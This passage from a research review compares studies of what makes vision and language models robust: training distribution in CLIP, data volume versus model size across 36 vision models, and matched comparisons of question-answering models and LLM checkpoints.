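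They then ran the opposite test, keeping varied images but removing nearly all the language. They pre-trained a network on about 15 million YFCC photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions. The classifier's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

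Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images in the training set, explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

Changing one factor at a time can miss an interaction, as the two-by-two example shows. The researchers tested captions with both ImageNet and YFCC photographs, so a combined effect of captions and varied images is unlikely. The evidence on the contrastive loss is less complete. The loss did not help on ImageNet, but it might still contribute when the images are varied, because the classifier trained on YFCC without captions also had contrastive pre-training. The researchers also trained a classifier on the labelled YFCC photographs alone, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

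"Training distribution" is also a broad answer, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in subjects, backgrounds, styles and how people selected the photographs. The study does not establish which of these differences matters. It covers natural changes, such as new viewpoints and drawings, and excludes adversarial perturbations by design.

### Data volume and model size in 36 vision models

Another approach is to compare many existing models and estimate the effects of several factors together. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered colours, laid geometric patterns over the images, and used existing sets of corrupted and artistic images. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the average over six categories of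 these tests. They call the tests attacks, but none involves searching for a particular model's weaknesses.

They first fitted the ASR to the amount of data and to model size separately, then to both together:

| Fit | Change in ASR with ten times as many images | Change in ASR with ten times as many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | −3.16 points | −13.39 points |
| Joint | −0.46 points | −12.53 points |

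Almost all of the apparent effect of data disappears in the joint fit. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. The data effect estimated in the separate fit therefore includes much of the effect associated with model size. If the joint fit is right, a study that looked only at data volume would overestimate its effect about sevenfold.

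The joint formula is

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

For a model with 100 million parameters and 10 million training images, the formula predicts an ASR of 34.2%. Ten times as many images would lower this to 33.8%, and ten times as many parameters would lower it to 21.7%. But the formula has no interaction term, so it implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. For the invented table of two models and two corpora, an additive formula of this kind would predict 85% and 65% for both models and be off by 5 points in every cell. Bubeck and Sellke's bound also combines the number of training examples with the number of parameters, but in that bound, more data makes a smooth fit harder for a model of a given size.

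The number of training images also does not reflect what they contain. DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest ASR, at 10.3% for its largest version. Two SigLIP models nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as much data. Many CLIP models had a higher ASR than their amount of data would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of images and captions collected from the web. But DINOv2 also differs from these models in its training method, and the study did not measure data quality, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust. The near-zero effect of dataset size in the joint fit is an average over very different datasets, so it does not show that more data is useless.

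The CLIP study found that the choice of images matters most, while this comparison found a large effect of model size. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, because a larger model can have a lower ASR without having greater effective robustness. For example, with invented numbers, a small model might score 75% on clean images and 63% on altered ones, while a large model scores 85% and 74%. If the alterations don't correct any existing errors, the ASR is 16% for the small model and 13% for the large one. But if ordinary models with the same clean accuracies also score 63% and 74% on the altered images, both models have zero effective robustness.

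### Matched comparisons of language models

The results on CLIP and the 36 vision models concern images. Similar studies exist for text, but they test how well models handle new kinds of text rather than how well they resist attacks.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models, most of them adapted to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on 15 other question-answering datasets, including some about news articles and product reviews, and measured effective robustness as in the CLIP study. Models with different architectures were equally robust when fine-tuned in the same way. Model size made little difference within the BERT and GPT-2 families. FreeLB, the adversarial training method, did not noticeably improve robustness.

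How a model was adapted to the task did matter. Models given only a question, or a few examples in the prompt, were more robust at a given accuracy than fine-tuned models. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of SQuAD examples used for fine-tuning rose from 16 to 1,024. The extra data improved performance on the task but made the models more specialised. The comparison of architectures did not control for the pre-training corpus, so the effects of architecture and corpus could have cancelled each other out, as the model effects do on average in the invented table.

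Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of language models saved during training) and compared models that differed in one factor but matched as closely as possible in the others. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on test tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. If changing a factor shifts the whole curve, models with the same loss on general text will have different losses on the tasks.

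Changing the pre-training corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser moved it only slightly, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text without attention. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve. A larger model usually reached a lower loss, but it stayed on the same curve as smaller models trained on the same data.

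This is strong evidence that pre-training data shapes how language models generalise, but it does not contradict the evidence that tokenisers affect robustness to typos. The test questions contained no deliberate misspellings, so a weakness that appears only when words break into unusual tokens would not have affected the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train every combination of corpus, tokeniser and architecture, which limits what they can learn about how the three interact.

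No equivalent study of adversarial attacks on text appears to have been published by October 2026. Such a study would involve pre-training at least two architectures on each of two corpora, fine-tuning every resulting model on each of two datasets with several random seeds, and attacking all the classifiers on the same test texts. With two architectures and 20 seeds, that would mean four pre-training runs and 160 fine-tuning runs. A smaller first step would be to analyse existing results from Dang and colleagues, who attacked both BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on training sets from the same nine corpora. This analysis would show how much of the variation in ASR comes from the corpus, the model and their interaction, but it could not separate the effect of the training texts from that of the test texts.
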